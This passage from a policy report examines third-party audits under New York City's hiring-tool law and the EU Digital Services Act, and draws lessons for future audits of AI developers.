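The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. Under the city's rules, this includes giving the tool's score more weight than any other criterion. An employer that gives the score a weight of 40%, and interviews and experience 30% each, therefore needs an audit. Another employer that uses the same tool but gives the score 30% and the other two criteria 35% each probably doesn't. Applicants can't see these weights, and each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it.

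### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices (3%). Fourteen of the reports came from the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, also a rate of about 5%.

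These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer without a published report may not use an automated tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may also have paid for an audit and hidden the result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that had complied but not those that hadn't, because nobody outside the companies knew how many employers the law covered. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

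Some employers probably hid bad results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. Withholding an audit can make financial sense. Wright and colleagues calculated that the fine for not complying could reach $547,500 a year, but a published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants win a much larger discrimination case. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports the researchers found were below 0.8.

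Later evidence makes the published results look less one-sided. Gerchick and colleagues found 116 audits, in 44 reports, published by early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Most ratios could still have been high, since each audit contains many, but this shows that employers didn't publish only flattering audits. They may still have withheld the worst ones.

### What the published audits missed

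Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the auditor leaves them out of the ratios, which can greatly change the result. Suppose 25 people of unknown sex also applied in the earlier example, and all were women. If the tool rejected them, it advanced 40 of 125 women, and the ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.64. If the tool advanced them, the ratio rises to 1.04.

Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked race or sex information for some applicants. They calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if all of those applicants belonged to the group in question, which they acknowledge is unlikely. If those applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure would be 28%.

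Some audits revealed almost nothing about the tool. The law lets auditors use test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports did so. In at least one, the auditor made up applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores give every group roughly the same result, so any tool would look fair. Another report that relied entirely on test data marked every result green.

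The reports were also hard to find and compare. The city has no central collection, and some employers overwrote each old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours gathering the reports. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, but couldn't tell whether the other employers had skipped an audit or stopped using the tool.

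### One problem or seventeen

A regulator could have resolved many of these doubts by asking employers for their records. In New York, that regulator is the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

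The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential ones. The department hadn't followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the experts in the city's technology office.

If all 17 problems were real violations, the city caught about one in 17. At that rate, a $1,500 fine costs each violator the city reviewed an average of $88. For other companies, the city waited for complaints, which applicants could rarely make because they seldom knew that a tool had scored them. Those who did complain by phone might not have reached the department, since 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never did.

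The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to fix how it handles complaints, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview companies and watch their tools in use. Like the repeat readings in Gujarat, the Comptroller's review compared two checks of the same evidence. Without it, people could have taken the city's single finding as proof that employers were obeying the law.

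### How the EU audits large platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act avoids New York's uncertainty about who is covered. The European Commission designates platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the list is public. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) could therefore identify Temu and XNXX as the only two of the 25 services with an audit duty that had not published a report by December 2025.

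The platform chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor must be independent and have proven expertise in risk management, and its fee can't depend on the result. It can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and it can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data.

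For each obligation, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific changes and a timetable. The platform then replies in a published audit implementation report, where it must justify rejecting any recommendation.

The third round of reports appeared in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes them as "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". Tech Policy Press, which published the article, built a searchable library of the reports that people can question through an AI assistant. This makes the reports easier to use, but readers shouldn't need such a tool to learn whether a platform passed.

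KPMG, which audits some of the platforms itself, compared the first two rounds.

| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Services audited | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Obligations rated positive | 72% | 79% |
| Obligations rated positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Obligations rated negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions are nearly useless for comparing platforms, because a service can fail overall while meeting most of its obligations. The opinions on each obligation are more informative. In 2025 the most common failure was not telling people promptly what the platform had decided about content they reported, or how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave 43% of platforms a negative opinion on this, up from 15% the year before.

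### When auditors decline to conclude

The percentages in the table leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. KPMG found that in 2025 auditors reached no conclusion for about 18% of services on whether they had properly assessed the risks they pose to society, 17% on whether they had reduced those risks, and 24% on whether they had given researchers access to public data. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

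The main reason was that the Commission was already investigating. In the first round, the accounting firm EY declined to give an opinion on 14 provisions at Facebook, arguing that the Commission might have contrary evidence. Holznagel (2025) replies in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that nothing in Article 37 allows auditors to skip these provisions, and that EY itself reported full cooperation from Facebook. An auditor could give an opinion on the evidence it has and warn that the Commission may know more. Declining leaves readers without an independent opinion on the provisions where there is most reason for suspicion.

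In the first round of audits, FTI Consulting gave X negative opinions on how X assessed and reduced risks, even though the Commission was investigating both. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, saying they might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision, and then hired another firm, BDO, which withheld its opinion on the matters under investigation.

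X was entitled to change auditors, and some audit laws require companies to do so. But as in Gujarat, a new auditor did little good when the company picked the replacement. Other auditors also saw that FTI had lost a client over a critical report.

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency duties. It based the fine on its own investigation and had not yet decided whether X had managed its risks properly. Albert also points out that the Commission had not formally addressed whether auditors may decline to give an opinion during an investigation. The Commission began evaluating the whole act in December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026), and that evaluation would be a good opportunity to settle the question.

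### Facebook's definition of "timely"

The act requires platforms to handle some complaints in a "timely" manner and to suspend people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. An auditor has to decide what these words mean before it can test whether a platform complies. In the first round, EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. EY instead used the text of the law and Meta's own definition where there was one.

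Holznagel reports that Facebook defined "timely" as within 72 hours and "frequently" as at least seven violations in a year. If a platform had chosen 30 days instead of 72 hours, an auditor using this method could still have given it a positive opinion. Publishing the definitions was still useful because outsiders can now criticize them.

The auditors were even more cautious about the algorithms that choose what people see. For its report on YouTube, EY checked documents and code but gave no opinion on how these systems were designed or operated. Holznagel found similar statements in reports by KPMG and Deloitte. Zornetta examined the audits of nineteen services in *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) and found significant difficulties even in verifying the services' transparency practices, which should be easier to check.

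### Little attention to deepfake labels

An auditor could examine deepfake labels when judging how a platform reduces its risks, because the act lists labelling as one possible measure. But none of the themes in KPMG's comparison of the 2025 audits concerns these labels. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* found that the reports varied widely across eight platforms in how they documented the similar duty to let influencers declare paid content and show that declaration to viewers.

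The EU's voluntary Code of Conduct on Disinformation includes commitments on deepfakes, but it became part of the audits only in the third round, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026). A similar code on hate speech became part of the audits a year earlier. Seven audited platforms had signed it, but auditors gave an overall opinion on only three of them.

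In March 2026, Indicator ran a far more direct check by uploading test files to social networks. An annual audit could include the same test at little cost, and the auditor could also use the platform's internal records to find out why some files had no label.

### The case for weak first rounds

Early audits may be worth having even if they are poor. Despite their criticism, Wright and colleagues think Local Law 144 is most likely to do good by making employers pause and measure what their tools do. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. The law also gave auditors paying work, and Gerchick and colleagues found that 11 auditing organizations had produced the published reports.

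There are signs of learning in Europe too. For each duty on recommendation algorithms, between 13% and 25% of audit opinions were negative in 2024, and none were in 2025. Auditors gave far more negative opinions in 2025 on notifying people about decisions, so leniency alone doesn't explain the drop. Wikipedia had no negative opinions in 2024 but the largest share in 2025.

But some of the overall improvement came from X, which received no negative audit opinions on individual obligations in 2025 after it replaced the auditor that had issued several. Platforms may also have improved their paperwork without improving protection. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, which compared the platforms' own risk reports, found no substantive change in how they addressed risks to elections and public debate.

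The evidence supports the optimistic view for specific duties, such as sending a notice on time, where an auditor can find a failure and check a year later whether it was fixed. The evidence is much weaker for open-ended duties, such as reducing risks to elections. A second or third round won't improve those audits much unless someone other than the platform defines adequate performance.

### Warning signs for audits of AI developers

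The same signs could show whether AI audits are becoming a formality. Each of them suggests something that outsiders or a regulator could measure.

| Warning sign | What to measure | Risk for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Companies decide whether they are covered | Published reports compared with an official list of companies | Low for Illinois audits, which have numerical thresholds |
| The company writes the standard | How often auditors reject or add to the company's criteria | High, because developers write their own safety frameworks |
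| People can't find or understand the reports | How long a reader needs to find each failure | Moderate; there will be few reports, but heavy redactions |
| Auditors decline to conclude | The share of duties without an opinion, and the reasons | High for companies facing lawsuits or investigations |
| The regulator doesn't follow up | Problems it missed that a second reviewer finds | High, because few officials have the expertise |

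New York's difficulty in counting covered employers mostly won't arise in Illinois. Only a handful of companies train models above the act's computing threshold, and most of them are well known. The state could publish a list of them using the disclosure statements that large developers must file from 2027. A missing report would then be a reason to investigate. But a developer could still narrow the audit by how it defines "model" and "deployment".

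Another difference is who controls the tool. Most New York employers rent their hiring software, and neither they nor their auditors typically have access to the vendor's model and training data. A frontier developer owns its model and can give an auditor full access. The New York employers' position is closer to that of a small image app's owner who relies on another company's watermark and may be unable to find out why it disappeared.

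AI safety is harder to measure than hiring bias. An impact ratio is simple to calculate, yet New York's audits still went wrong because auditors chose poor data or lacked information about applicants. There is no comparable measure of whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Marking AI-generated content is more like hiring because an auditor can calculate a detection rate, but leaving out a product whose watermark fails would distort that rate, just as missing applicants distort an impact ratio.

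Auditors in Illinois could decline to reach a conclusion, as auditors in Europe have, as early as the first audits. If California's suit against OpenAI is still in court in 2028, the company's auditor might decline to judge whether OpenAI follows its framework when it tests dangerous models. Illinois could prevent this by requiring an opinion based on the available evidence, even during a lawsuit or investigation. It could also require a developer that replaces an auditor that criticized it to explain the change publicly, and require the new auditor to report whether the developer fixed each problem the old one found.
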